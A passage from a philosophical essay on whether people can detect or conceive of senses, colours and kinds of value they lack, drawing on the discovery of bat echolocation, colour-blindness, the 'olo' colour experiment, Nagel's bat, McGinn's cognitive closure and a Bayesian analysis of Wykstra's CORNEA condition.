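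Humans may also respond to magnetic fields. In 2019, Wang and colleagues reported that when they rotated a magnetic field about as strong as the Earth's around volunteers, a brain-wave rhythm weakened in some of them, though none of the volunteers noticed anything.

Whether this would count as a sense depends on how we define one. Gray's *On the Nature of the Senses* discusses a strict definition from the philosopher Brian Keeley, under which an animal has a sense if it has an organ, properly connected to its nervous system, that responds to some physical type of energy, helps the animal to act, and evolved to do so. These conditions rule out useless remnants and accidental sensitivities. A change in brain waves shows at most that something in the body responds to the field. To meet Keeley's definition, researchers would also have to find the organ and show that people use what it detects,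 or at least that it evolved for such a use.

### What the discoverers did

In each successful case, biologists began with behaviour that the known senses did not seem to explain, such as a blinded bat flying between twigs. They looked for a physical signal that could carry the information the animal needed. They then interfered with the animal's ability to receive that signal and checked whether its performance changed as expected.

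Each step guards against a particular mistake. Spallanzani and Jurine had observed the behaviour and tested bats with blocked ears, but they had not detected a signal, so Cuvier could dismiss their result as absurd. Cuvier had only a hypothesis, which he would have had to reject if he had taken the experiments on varnished bats seriously. In 1938 Pierce and Griffin had detected the signal but had not shown that bats used it.

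Finding these senses did not require anyone to imagine what it is like to echolocate or to feel an electric field. Lissmann presumably could not imagine the fish's experience any better than Darwin could, but he could show that they had an electric sense because it affected their behavior. Nobody has a comparable test for an unknown kind of value.

### Gaps that people did not notice in themselves

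Blind people often learn from others that they lack something, as Montaigne thought. But some people hear others talk about an experience every day for years without realising that they lack it.

Slate Star Codex Abridged's *What Universal Human Experiences Are You Missing Without Realizing It?* (2014) reprints an account by someone who has never been able to smell. As a child, the writer praised the smell of dinner, bent down to sniff roses, and held their nose while eating Brussels sprouts. Nobody, including the writer, suspected anything. Then, for a school assignment, the writer had to describe the Garden of Eden using all five senses. They could imagine how a peach looked, felt, tasted and even sounded when squeezed, but could only describe its smell as "good" and the smell of garbage as "bad". After a few minutes' thought, the writer realised that they knew these words but had no experience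 of smell behind them.

This is one person's recollection from a question-and-answer website, and it may have become neater in the telling. It is still believable, because the child could have learned everything they did by imitation. A child soon picks up which things people call smelly, so the gap shows only when someone asks a question whose answer the child hasn't already heard.

John Dalton, the chemist known for his atomic theory, was in his twenties when he discovered that he was colour-blind. He had supposed that people were merely careless in naming colours. Then he noticed that a geranium that looked blue to him by day looked red by candlelight. His friends, apart from his brother, saw no such change, and careless naming couldn't explain that disagreement. He described his condition in a paper of 1794.

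People today often learn they are colour-blind from a test in which they try to read a number made of coloured dots. Slate Star Codex describes a friend of its author who learned of his colour blindness only in his teens, though he had presumably heard people say thousands of times that a traffic light had turned from red to green.

Francis Galton conducted the best-known survey of this kind in 1880. He asked people to picture their breakfast table and say how bright, sharp and colourful the image was. Some described a scene almost as vivid as the real one. Others, including several scientists, replied that they saw nothing, had always taken the "mind's eye" as a figure of speech, and doubted that anyone had such images. As Slate Star Codex Abridged points out, people with vivid imagery had not noticed the difference either, because those without it used the same expressions so well.

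The scientists who doubted that others had mental pictures were like Locke's blind man who insists that there are no colours. They could explain reports of mental pictures as figures of speech, which was reasonable because people do speak figuratively. Anyone who lists the kinds of value by consulting his own experience could make the same mistake. If someone else reports a kind of value he has never noticed, he can always decide that she is describing pleasure in fancy language.

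Galton had to rely on descriptions, however, and two people with the same imagery might have described it differently, one as "dim" and the other as "fairly clear". The dot test avoids this problem, because a person either reads the number or doesn't. Psychologists who study *aphantasia*, the modern name for a lack of mental imagery, have therefore looked for signs that don't depend on self-description, such as whether people's pupils narrow when they imagine a bright light.

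People can also fail to notice a sense they have. Some blind people can tell they are approaching a wall before they touch it, and many of them said they felt it on the skin of the face. The ability came to be called "facial vision". In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot described a blind man who could do this, and thought the man felt the air move. A twentieth-century survey listed fourteen competing theories, some of them occult.

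Supa, Cotzin and Dallenbach settled the question with experiments at Cornell University, published in 1944. They found that people lost the ability when they could not hear but kept it when they had only hearing to go on. The walkers had been picking up echoes, including those of their own footsteps. According to Science News, Griffin chose the word "echolocation" in the same year to cover people as well as bats.

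Diderot, writing about blind people, and Cuvier, writing about bats, both attributed to touch an ability to sense obstacles that depends on hearing. Blind people who had the ability made the same mistake, even though they, unlike bats, could describe their own experience.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon concluded that people can be badly wrong about their own current experience. They added that sighted people, too, can hear the difference between open space and a nearby wall, though most would deny it. Anyone can try this by closing their eyes and speaking while moving a hand towards and away from their mouth.

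One can object that the blind walkers were wrong only about the cause. Perhaps the echoes really did produce a feeling of pressure on the face. If so, the walkers were right when they introspected on how the experience felt, and wrong only when they inferred which organ was responsible. Similarly, a man with a trapped nerve in his back may feel pain in his leg, and he is right about where it hurts even if he is wrong about where the injury is.

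The objection limits what facial vision shows about introspection, but it doesn't show that people know their senses well enough to list them by reflection alone. The walkers used a sense every day for years without knowing which one it was. They also used echoes to detect something that most people would have said human ears can't detect.

### A map of possible senses

Nobody knows what it is like to sense an electric field, if it is like anything, but we can still compare that sense with others. *The Space of Sensory Modalities*, by Macpherson, proposes a map of all the actual senses and many merely possible ones, placed closer together the more alike they are.

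Philosophers have usually told the senses apart by one of four criteria: what a sense represents, what it is like to use it, the physical stimulus that reaches the organ, or the organ itself. These can give different answers. Echolocation informs a bat about solid objects at a distance, as sight does for us, but it works with ears and sound. The criteria also conflict for the pit viper, which has eyes and, below them, a pair of pits that respond to infrared radiation from warm bodies. In experiments that Griffin describes, such snakes struck accurately at warm targets when they couldn't see, but not at targets as cool as their surroundings. Light and infrared are both electromagnetic radiation. Gray points out that if we count senses by type of energy, as Keeley does, the viper's eyes and pits belong to a single sense, but the biologists who study these snakes count two.

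Macpherson thinks that the senses differ by degree, and that it is enough to record where each one falls on all four criteria, without choosing between them. It is difficult, though, to find scales that put the senses in a meaningful order. Light, sound and chemicals, for example, could be placed along a line in any order equally well, and the distances between them would mean nothing.

So she takes her scales from physics. Wavelength is an obvious choice for senses that detect electromagnetic radiation. Human vision would cover about 400 to 700 nanometres, bee vision would extend into the ultraviolet, and an X-ray sense would lie far beyond both. But smell has no place on this scale. Putting it at zero would mean that it detects the absence of radiation, but smell detects neither radiation nor its absence.

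One way round this is to give each wavelength its own scale, so that one measures how sensitive a sense is to radiation of 550 nanometres, another how sensitive it is to 551, and so on. Smell then scores zero on all of them. But the map no longer records that 550 nanometres is close to 551 and far from X-ray wavelengths, so it can't show that human vision is more like bee vision than like an X-ray sense.

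Macpherson's solution is to use two scales together, one for wavelength and one for sensitivity, so that each sense becomes a line on a graph. The line for human vision rises above zero only between 400 and 700 nanometres, and the line for smell stays at zero. She adds similar pairs of scales for sound and other stimuli, and scales for the make-up of the sense organ, such as its carbon content. The complete map has too many dimensions to draw, but a statistical technique called principal component analysis can combine them into a few while keeping as much information as possible about which senses are alike. She hopes the combined scales may reveal important differences between senses that nobody had thought of.

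Distances on the map also depend on the units. If we draw one scale twice as long, senses that differ on it will look further apart. Macpherson recommends the standard remedy of dividing the values on each scale by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. The choice of units then no longer affects which senses look alike, but all the scales count equally, and some may be more important than others. She allows people to give more weight to the scales they think matter most, though the map will then partly reflect what they already believed.

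Despite these difficulties, the map clarifies what it means to say that there could be senses humans lack. An X-ray sense has a place on it, at a definite distance from vision, whether or not anyone could imagine a new colour that it might reveal. The scales from physics locate the missing detector, but they do not include what it would be like to have the sense, which is one of Macpherson's four criteria.

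The map also depends on what physicists have discovered. Someone who drew it in 1700 would have left out X-rays and had no way of knowing that anything was missing. Macpherson's list is much better than Aristotle's four elements, but Macpherson, like Aristotle, cannot know whether it is complete.

### The cases that nobody found

These examples include only senses that were eventually discovered, so they are a poor guide to how many remain unknown. The history of research on bats does not show that biologists will eventually discover every sense, or that many are left to discover. They may already have found nearly all of them.

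The senses discovered so far are also likely to be the easy ones to find. Bats behave conspicuously, a microphone can detect their calls, and an experimenter can plug their ears. Even so, nearly a century and a half passed between Spallanzani's experiment with an owl and the 1941 experiments that sealed bats' mouths. A sense that made little difference to an animal's behaviour, or that responded to something no instrument yet measures, would be much harder to find.

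The human cases also depended on other people who had the missing experience. Dalton could compare himself with his friends, and Galton's scientists could compare themselves with people who saw their breakfast tables in their minds. If no human has an experience, an animal that has it might still give us a clue, but only if the experience leads the animal to do something we can't otherwise explain.

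## How far imagination and description reach beyond experience

People can imagine or describe some things they have never experienced, but the further those things are from their experience, the less they can understand about them. They can picture a shade of blue they have never seen. They can describe a colour outside the rainbow but not picture it, and biologists can study a fish's electric sense without being able to imagine having it. People can say little about a kind of thing nobody has thought of, except that there may be one.

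### Hume's missing shade

The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed with Locke that simple ideas come from experience, but he described an exception in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). A man has seen every shade of blue but one. When someone lays out the others from the deepest to the lightest, he notices a bigger jump between two neighbours than anywhere else. Hume thought the man could supply the missing shade from imagination, but he considered the case too unusual to justify giving up his general rule.

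Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, explains that we can work out how an unseen shade of blue between two familiar ones would have to look from the shades we know. We already know that it is blue, darker than one neighbour and lighter than the other, so there is little left to invent. Macpherson, in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, accepts that this is probably an exception to the rule that people cannot visually imagine colours they have not seen, but says it matters little because the colour is hardly new. She compares it to imagining a golden mountain, which anyone who has seen gold and a mountain can do.

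The man can also see where something is missing because the series has a gap, whereas a missing sense leaves no such gap.

Continuing a series past its end is harder. Macpherson quotes George MacDonald's fairy tale "The Golden Key", in which the hero sees a rainbow with further shades beyond the violet and an unknown colour before the red. Readers understand the description and know where the new colours would be. But the colour before the red has a familiar neighbour on only one side, and most people who try to picture it will probably imagine a deeper red.

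### Fred's tomatoes

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a man called Fred who sees a colour nobody else can see. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, the same way every time, and calls their colours "red1" and "red2", though the tomatoes all look red to everyone else. Jackson says that we are to Fred as a totally red-green colour-blind person is to us.

Thompson points out that people's colour vision can differ in *sensitivity* or in *type*. A person with greater sensitivity may see more shades between red and yellow than another does. As an example of a difference in type, someone with normal vision needs to mix three other lights to match any given light, while most colour-blind people need only two. Fred's vision differs from ours in type, so red2 is a hue with many shades of its own, all invisible to us, rather than a missing shade of red.

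Fred might be seeing a kind of shimmer or lustre that we miss, rather than a colour. Wittgenstein remarked that there is no commonly accepted criterion for what is a colour, unless it is one of ours. Our colours form a closed system. The hues run from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red, and each can be made lighter or darker, paler or more vivid. Together they form a three-dimensional solid with no empty places. The philosopher Bernard Harrison concluded that anything with no place in this arrangement is not a colour.

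Thompson thinks Harrison showed only that a new hue could not fit into *our* colour space. The hue could still belong to a larger space that contains ours, just as ours contains the colours a red-green colour-blind person sees. But Thompson thinks we would have good reason to call the new quality a colour only if a *resemblance route*, a series of gradually changing colours, led to it from one of our hues.

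This requirement answers Harrison but limits what we can learn from Fred's case about unknown kinds of experience. Any experience that meets it is a new member of a family we already know. An experience not linked by resemblance to any of ours would be far stranger than red2.

Thompson argues that we could find out a great deal about Fred. His colour space would have four dimensions. If every hue must have an opposite, as red seems to have green, Fred sees a new *pair* of hues, and he may also see mixtures of three hues where we see mixtures of at most two. He could tell us that one of the new hues was warm, like red and yellow, and the other cool, like blue and green. Experimenters could count the smallest steps he notices between red and a new hue, and might discover that his two groups of tomatoes reflect ultraviolet light differently.

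Jackson would reply that we still wouldn't know what the new colours look like. Thompson grants that a colour-blind person could learn all the corresponding facts about us without knowing how red looks. But he doubts that anyone can say in advance what a completed science would leave out, and he objects to the idea that what is missing is a simple quality each colour has independently of the others. He could make sense of a new hue only by describing its relations to other hues.

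This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we would know nothing about Fred's experience. It is less effective against Jackson's main point, because Thompson doesn't explain how knowing a colour's relations would let us picture it.

There may be real people like Fred. Colour vision depends on cone cells in the retina. Most people have three types, but some women have a fourth. Macpherson describes a study in which Jordan and colleagues (2010) tested 24 such women. They showed each woman three lights and asked her to pick the odd one out. Two were pure orange, and the third was a mixture of red and green that looks the same orange to most people. Only one woman passed all the tests, and she did so quickly.

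Macpherson considers it overwhelmingly plausible that people like the woman tested see colours that others do not. The test shows only that the lights look different to her, so she might merely see finer gradations of familiar colours. Newall rejects that view in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, arguing from scientific and anecdotal evidence that such people see elementary colours that the rest of us cannot see or imagine. The anecdotes are hard to interpret because these women learned their colour words from people who do not see the extra colours.

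### Reddish green

Psychologists have also tried to show people with normal vision colours they had never seen. According to the standard theory, the visual system codes colours in opposed pairs, red against green and blue against yellow, so a stronger signal for one means a weaker signal for the other. People can therefore see a reddish blue (purple) but should never see a reddish green. Some philosophers have even claimed that the concept of a reddish green makes no sense.

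Crane and Piantanida tried to make people see a reddish green in 1983, in an experiment that Macpherson describes. When an image stays perfectly still on the retina, it fades, and the brain fills the area with the surrounding colour. The experimenters showed people a red stripe next to a green one and used an eye-tracker to keep the boundary between them still on the retina. The brain then had to fill an area with red on one side and green on the other.

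Some people saw a fine pattern of red and green dots, others saw islands of one colour on a background of the other, and the rest saw a colour they said they had never seen before. Some of this last group called it a reddish green, but others, including an artist with a large colour vocabulary, could not name it. Blue and yellow stripes gave corresponding results.

Hsieh and Tse suspected that these people had seen an ordinary colour and described it badly. In their version of the experiment, participants adjusted a patch of colour until it matched what they saw in the filled-in area. For red and green, they chose an ordinary brownish colour.

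But Hsieh and Tse relied on people to keep their eyes still and did not use an eye-tracker. Billock and colleagues (2001) did use one, and also adjusted the red and green until they were equally bright for each person. Six of the seven people then reported new colours, and the seventh saw grey. Some described a uniform mixture in which red and green were as clear as red and blue are in purple. When the stripes were not equally bright, people saw only dots or islands, which may explain why Crane and Piantanida's subjects disagreed.

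Billock and colleagues did not ask people to match the new colour with an ordinary one, so nobody has ruled out Hsieh and Tse's explanation for these results. Macpherson still considers the evidence fairly substantial.

People in these experiments said they could imagine the colours afterwards but not beforehand. If they were right, their earlier failure to imagine reddish green was no evidence that such an experience was impossible. They understood the phrase "reddish green" before they had the experience, and Crane and Piantanida understood it well enough to design an experiment. Macpherson suspects that many philosophers have ruled out experiences because they could not picture them. She traces one example to Aristotle, who claimed without argument that all visual experience is of colour or of black, white and grey.

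Theorists have derived descriptions of new colours before looking for them. The theory of opposed pairs implies that someone who stares at yellow and then looks at a black surface should see a blue as dark as the deepest black. The philosopher Paul Churchland says that people do see this colour, and that it is obviously blue. But the theory also implies that people who stare at red and then look at white should see a green after-image, whereas they actually see a blue-green one. Macpherson therefore wants more experiments before anyone relies on colours of this kind.

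### Olo

In 2025, Fong, Doyle and colleagues, a team in California and Washington State, reported a colour outside the normal human range, which they called "olo" (*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*). The eye's L, M and S cones respond most strongly to long, medium and short wavelengths respectively. Their ranges overlap, so any wavelength that stimulates M cones also stimulates some of the others. To get round this, the team mapped between one and two thousand cones in each person's eye, tracked the eye's tiny movements, and aimed about 100,000 pulses of laser light a second at the M cones alone. The person saw a square about as wide as a little fingernail at arm's length, slightly to one side of where they were looking.

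Five people with normal colour vision took part. Three were co-authors who knew the study's purpose but not which condition they were seeing, and the other two belonged to a laboratory involved in the work. Together they made 222 colour matches, including matches for other colours the device produced. The square showed the laser-made colour for a second, went dark, and then showed an adjustable colour, which the person changed until the two looked the same.

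Nobody could match olo directly, even with nearly pure light of a single wavelength, which gives the most vivid colours that ordinary light can produce. They first had to dilute olo with white. If olo plus some white matches a pure teal, then in the arithmetic of colour matching

$$\text{olo} = \text{teal} - \text{white},$$

which puts olo outside the range of ordinary light. Asked to rate how vivid the colours were, people always gave olo 4 out of 4, while the pure lights of similar hue averaged 2.9.

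As a control, the team sometimes moved each pulse two cones away from its target. People then saw the laser's own colour, as expected if olo depended on hitting the right cells. In another test, people had to judge the orientation of a red line on an olo background. They could do this when the pulses hit their targets, but could only guess when the pulses missed.

These results are better evidence than the reports of reddish green, because participants had to find a match. But the sample was small, and most participants were co-authors. The device was also imprecise. The team estimates that neighbouring cones captured two-thirds of the light, so nobody has yet seen what stimulating only the M cones would look like.

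Vision scientists disagree mostly about what to call the result. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), John Mollon calls the experiment impressive but says that olo is a teal, only more saturated than any we usually see. He suspects that people can get a similar effect by staring at the complementary colour before looking at a blue-green light. John Barbur calls olo a more saturated green, according to GB News' *Scientists claim to have discovered new colour never seen before*. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the team can fairly claim a new colour, because nothing in nature stimulates the cones this way, but adds that the brain evidently interprets the signal as a kind of green. The team describes olo in similar terms, as a highly saturated bluish-green teal unlike anything in the real world, according to Science Friday.

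Olo is not a novel hue by Thompson's definition, since a novel hue would be neither bluish nor greenish. Macpherson also requires a new hue, and the subjects described olo with familiar names such as "teal" and "green". So olo is more like the colours at the edge of MacDonald's rainbow than like Fred's red2. It continues a familiar series past its usual end, and someone who has never seen it can get some idea of it by thinking of a teal and then a more vivid one.

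The same technique might eventually test a case like Fred's. Fong and colleagues suggest stimulating some cones as if they contained a fourth pigment, to see whether a person with normal vision could come to see the extra colours. Nobody yet knows whether an adult brain could use the new signals.

### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel considers someone who tries to imagine a bat's life by picturing himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic. This tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, whereas Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

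As Thompson explains, Nagel argues that facts about a creature's experience are essentially connected to its point of view, and asks how an objective, physical description could reveal them. Jackson infers that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false, but Nagel concludes only that we do not yet understand how it could be true.

At the end of the essay, Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to creatures that cannot have them. It would not depend on imagination or empathy. We might use it to explain to someone blind from birth what seeing is like. Nagel thinks comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" are of little use. He expects descriptions of the structure of perception to be more useful, though he thinks they would still leave something out.

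We can already describe some features of an experience to people who cannot have it. We can tell a blind person that orange lies between red and yellow, that distant things look smaller, and that we see a whole room at once but have to feel our way round it piece by piece. With bats, we can start from the physics of echoes. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from an object about 1.7 metres away. If a bat notices small differences in this delay, it can tell distances apart by ear, and its experience, if it has any, may present objects as nearer or further.

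A creature can respond to a difference without experiencing it, so its responses don't prove that it experiences the difference. A correct description of how experiences relate to each other also doesn't settle what they are like. Macpherson points out that an entirely different set of qualities, related to each other in the same way as our colours, would fit the same description.

### Experiences with details left out

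In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell agrees that we cannot know what an alien experience feels like, but thinks we can discover surprising things about its structure. She argues that an experience can be *sparse*, meaning that it leaves out details we would expect any such experience to include. For example, a creature might see a bird as being somewhere without seeing it in any particular place.

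The sentence "A man walks into a bar" leaves out the man's height and clothes. Yetter-Chappell means something stranger, an experience that *itself* lacks such detail. Blurred vision doesn't qualify, because a printer could reproduce exactly how the blur looks, so nothing about the appearance is missing.

Her first example is colour at the edge of vision. When she looks straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle off to one side, it looks light and definitely coloured, but not any particular colour. She points out that the outer part of the retina has far fewer cones than the centre, and that the brain discards more of the information they send. When the way an experience seems agrees with what we know about the eye and brain, she thinks we should assume that it is the way it seems, rather than that it includes a particular colour she fails to notice.

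We have more trouble believing in sparse experiences of space. To help, Yetter-Chappell imagines a philosopher dog. Dogs can tell which nostril a smell reaches first and so sense where it comes from. The philosopher dog thinks every smell must come from somewhere, so nobody could experience a smell without experiencing its location. We know the dog is wrong, because we smell bread without smelling where it is. A philosopher barn owl, which can locate a sound to within two or three degrees, might similarly deny that anyone could have our vague impression that a baby is crying somewhere to the right.

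Sextus's man without sight or hearing denies that there are qualities beyond those he perceives. The dog and the owl make the opposite mistake. Their experience has a detail that ours lacks, and they cannot conceive of an experience without it.

Yetter-Chappell proposes a principle for getting from these cases to stranger ones, which she calls "More of the Same". If an experience can leave out some detail in a certain respect, then another creature's experience could leave out more. For example, if we can hear a cry as coming from somewhere within a 30-degree range, some creature could hear it as coming from somewhere within a 60-degree range. She thinks any limit would be arbitrary, and that there are no arbitrary limits on what is possible.

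Yetter-Chappell uses the principle to defend an idea Berkeley ridiculed, the mental image of a triangle that is neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene. If images are made of separate dots, as on a screen, such a triangle is impossible, because every dot has to be somewhere. But some cells in the visual system respond to whole edges and curves. Experience might likewise be built from lines, in which case a creature could see three straight lines that meet without seeing them meet at any particular points. Like Berkeley, Yetter-Chappell cannot picture this triangle.

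The principle is reasonable for small steps, but it may not support her full conclusion. We can always cut a strip of paper narrower, but at zero width there is no strip. Similarly, an image that left out every relation between its lines might no longer be an image of a triangle. The step from dots to lines is also speculative, since she admits that experience may not be built the way the brain processes it.

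Yetter-Chappell expects artificial minds, if they become conscious, to be especially capable of sparse experience, because engineers can choose which details a system records. A program might store an object as red and round, or only as red. She recognises that storing so little information is easy, but that an *experience* with so little in it would be surprising.

Alien experiences that are sparser than ours are among the easier ones to describe, because they contain nothing new and we can describe them by taking something away from our own. To describe a richer experience, we have to add something, and we can do that only when we know the added feature from elsewhere. For example, we can say that the smells a dog perceives have locations because we know about location from sight and touch.

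### Saying only that there is something else

Someone who can't describe an unknown kind of value or perception can still say "there may be some kind that isn't on our list", because this general claim doesn't require an example.

The history of chemistry shows how little information such a statement contains. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in a table, he found gaps, as Hume's man did among the blues. In 1871 he predicted that an element with an atomic weight of about 72 would fill one of them, and chemists found that element, germanium, in 1886. But he left no gap for argon and its relatives, because their whole column was missing and the table looked complete without it. Before chemists discovered argon in 1894, one of them could have said correctly that the table was missing a family of elements, but this would not have helped him look for them.

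Even people who cannot picture the colour can use the description "whatever Fred sees when he calls a tomato red2", because it picks out one particular thing that they can learn more about by studying Fred and his tomatoes. The description "some kind of value that nobody has thought of" is much less useful. It doesn't pick out anything, so we wouldn't recognise such a value if we came across it.

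The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued that in some cases we will never get beyond this kind of reference. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot grasp that property through any of its ways of forming concepts. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

McGinn's main example for humans is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He believes this property exists and is perfectly natural, even though he thinks we cannot grasp it. Introspection reveals our experiences but not the brain. Observing the brain, even with instruments, reveals only more things in space, and nothing that shows why experience should accompany them. He adds that we cannot infer the property either, because we explain what we observe by introducing only more things of the same general sort.

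The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists have introduced concepts, such as curved space-time, that are very unlike anything they can see, and they used mathematics to do it. Nobody can picture a cube in four dimensions, but anyone can calculate that if its sides are one metre long, the distance between opposite corners is

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2}=2 \text{ metres}.$$

People can also represent more by using instruments and working together. An ultraviolet camera turns patterns we cannot see into ones we can. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, a proof thousands of pages long that hardly anyone could hold in their head. Humanity can therefore represent much that one person could not think of alone.

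McGinn's defenders can answer that a tool helps only a mind that can use it. A dog, for example, cannot learn what a mortgage is by being given a calculator. One reply, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a dog cannot even wonder about mortgages, while we understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. But Edward's chess-playing child also understood the question of why the player had resigned, and could never follow the answer. So the examples of mathematics and cooperation show that humans can understand more than a person thinking alone would expect, but they do not settle whether some things remain beyond human understanding.

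A person can fail to imagine something and still be able to conceive of it. An ethicist who tries and fails to picture a life with some further kind of good in it has tested only his imagination. To find out whether he can conceive of such a good, he would have to try to describe what sort of thing could have it, whether it comes in degrees, and how it compares with the goods he already knows.

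## When failing to conceive something is evidence that it does not exist

If an ethicist tries as hard as he can to conceive of another kind of good and fails, whether this is evidence that there is none depends on how likely he was to succeed if there was one. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can conclude that there isn't one, but he can't conclude that there are no ants just because he sees none, since he would probably have missed them.

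### A rule for failed attempts

Probability theory provides a rule for such cases. Let $p$ be the probability that a kind exists, before we take into account that nobody has conceived of it. Let $c$ be the chance that we would have conceived of it if it exists, and $f$ the chance that we would have conceived of it if it does not. After we fail to conceive of it, the probability that it exists is

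$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the kind exists and we have not conceived of it. The denominator adds the chance that it doesn't exist and we have not conceived of it, which gives the total chance that we have not conceived of it.

Failing to conceive of a kind can be strong evidence that it doesn't exist or almost no evidence, depending on $c$. Suppose there are 1,000 possible kinds, each with probability $p = 0.3$ of existing, so that about 300 exist. If $c$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0, people conceive of 270 of the kinds that exist and none of the others. Of the 730 kinds nobody has conceived of, 30 exist, or about 4 per cent. If $c$ is only 0.05, people conceive of 15 kinds, and 285 of the remaining 985 exist, or about 29 per cent.

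In practice $f$ is often above zero, because people think of many things that don't exist. Chemists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. If $c$ and $f$ are both 0.4, people fail to conceive of 180 kinds that exist and 420 that don't. Of these 600 kinds, 30 per cent exist, the same percentage we started with. This would happen if what exists had no influence on the ideas people made up.

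The rule is simpler when we put it in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-c}{1-f}.$$

Here $c$ is the probability that we would conceive of a kind if it existed, and $f$ is the probability that we would conceive of it if it didn't. If the kind starts with a 0.3 probability of existing, the odds are 3 to 7. With $c$ at 0.9 and $f$ at 0, failing to conceive of it lowers those odds to 3 to 70. The failure is evidence against the kind only to the extent that its existence would have made us more likely to conceive of it. Anyone who claims that such a failure is never evidence is assuming that $c$ always equals $f$, while treating it as proof requires assuming that $c$ is 1, so that nobody could have missed the kind if it existed.

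Failing to conceive of a thing can even make its existence more probable, if $f$ is greater than $c$. Suppose a government with a secret police bans all spy novels, so that its citizens are less likely to think of a secret police than people in a country without one. If $c$ is 0.2 and $f$ is 0.5, a citizen's failure to think of a secret police raises the probability that one exists from 30 to about 41 per cent.

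The size of $c$ depends on the kind of value or perception and on who has looked for it. If many humans had a certain experience, one of them would probably have mentioned it, although others might not have understood, just as some scientists took the "mind's eye" for a figure of speech. If only bats had the experience, we would be much less likely to have thought of it.

Ethicists usually want to know whether there is *any* further kind of value, and there might be several. Suppose there are ten, and that people had an independent 5 per cent chance of thinking of each. The chance that they missed all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, whereas the chance of missing a single kind is 0.95. Their failure is therefore better evidence against ten unknown kinds than against one. But the chances may not be independent. If humans lack a mental ability that conceiving of each kind requires, they will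 miss all of them, however many there are.

### Wykstra's condition

The philosopher of religion William Rowe argued that since we can see no good that would justify God in allowing certain suffering, there probably is none. His critics call this step from "we see no X" to "there is probably no X" a *noseeum inference*, after biting insects too small to see.

In reply to Rowe, Stephen Wykstra proposed the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access (CORNEA) in 1984. It allows a person to claim that something appears to be so only if she can reasonably believe that, given her abilities and how she has used them, things would probably look different to her if it were not so. Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, illustrate it with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor and looks at it carefully. He sees no viruses, so he concludes that there are none and gets ready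 to use it on a patient. He would have seen no viruses even if there were some, so he isn't even entitled to say that the needle *appears* to be free of them.

An ethicist's failure to conceive of further kinds of value is weaker evidence that none exist if she has thought about the question for five minutes than if she has spent years on it and read what people in other traditions have written about it.

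Wykstra first thought that failing to see any justifying good was no evidence at all against there being one. According to Boyce, in *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, Wykstra later retreated to the claim that it is not *levering* evidence. Levering evidence is strong enough to move a reasonable person from being evenly undecided about a claim to believing it. Wykstra and Perrine represent this shift as a rise in probability from about 0.5 to at least 0.99.

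Weaker evidence can still change how probable something is. Wykstra and Perrine give the example of a card player who glimpses that the next card is red. This doubles the probability that it is the jack of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but he would be foolish to believe that it is. Similarly, if $p$ is 0.3, $c$ is 0.4 and $f$ is 0, failing to conceive of a kind lowers the probability that it exists from 30 to about 20 per cent, which does not justify certainty that it does not exist.

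In terms of probability, CORNEA requires that it be reasonable to believe that $1-c$ is below 0.5, meaning that if the kind existed, we would more likely than not have conceived of it. Perrine's *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism* derives this condition from Bayes' theorem, which also underlies the rule above. The proof mistakenly puts the probability that the thing exists and we have missed it at no more than 0.052, when the limit should be about 0.005. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, but the correct figure shows how weak CORNEA's requirement is. Someone who starts out evenly undecided can reach 99 per cent confidence that a kind doesn't exist only if $c$ is at least about 0.99, even when $f$ is zero.

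CORNEA also leaves out $f$. Perrine discusses an objection from Benton, Hawthorne and Isaacs, who imagine that the doctor also rolls a die and gets a 3. His evidence is now that he sees no viruses and that he rolled a 3. If there are viruses on the needle, the chance of both is only 1 in 6, so his evidence passes CORNEA's test, even though the die has nothing to do with viruses. Perrine replies that CORNEA is only one of several conditions that levering evidence must satisfy. The doctor's evidence fails another one, because it is just as likely if the needle is clean. The rule for failed attempts covers both conditions because it compares the two chances.

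Wykstra and Perrine distinguish between being entitled to treat something as strong evidence and its actually being strong evidence. Suppose Sextus's man without sight or hearing has excellent reasons to believe his three senses reveal everything. He could then satisfy CORNEA when he infers that nothing visible exists, because he reasonably believes he would have noticed anything visible. His evidence is still weak, because he is wrong about what he would have noticed. An ethicist who has good reason to think he would have conceived of any further kind of value could be wrong in the same way.

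Some philosophers would let the ethicist rely on how things seem to him. Michael Huemer's principle of *phenomenal conservatism* implies that someone whose list of values seems complete to him is justified in believing that it is, unless he has reason to doubt it. Perrine agrees that this principle conflicts with CORNEA and rejects it. But the two principles may not differ much in practice. Once someone realises that his list would seem complete to him whether or not it was, he has a reason for doubt, and phenomenal conservatism no longer justifies his belief.

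### The lottery ticket

Justin McBrayer argues in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009) that CORNEA rules out a lot of good evidence. Suppose Holt has one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery and concludes from the odds that he will lose. This is surely good reasoning. But everything would look the same to him now if he were going to win, so CORNEA seems to imply that he has no evidence that he will lose. In *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited* (2021), Melchior says the orthodox view is that beliefs we reach by induction fail tests of this sort.

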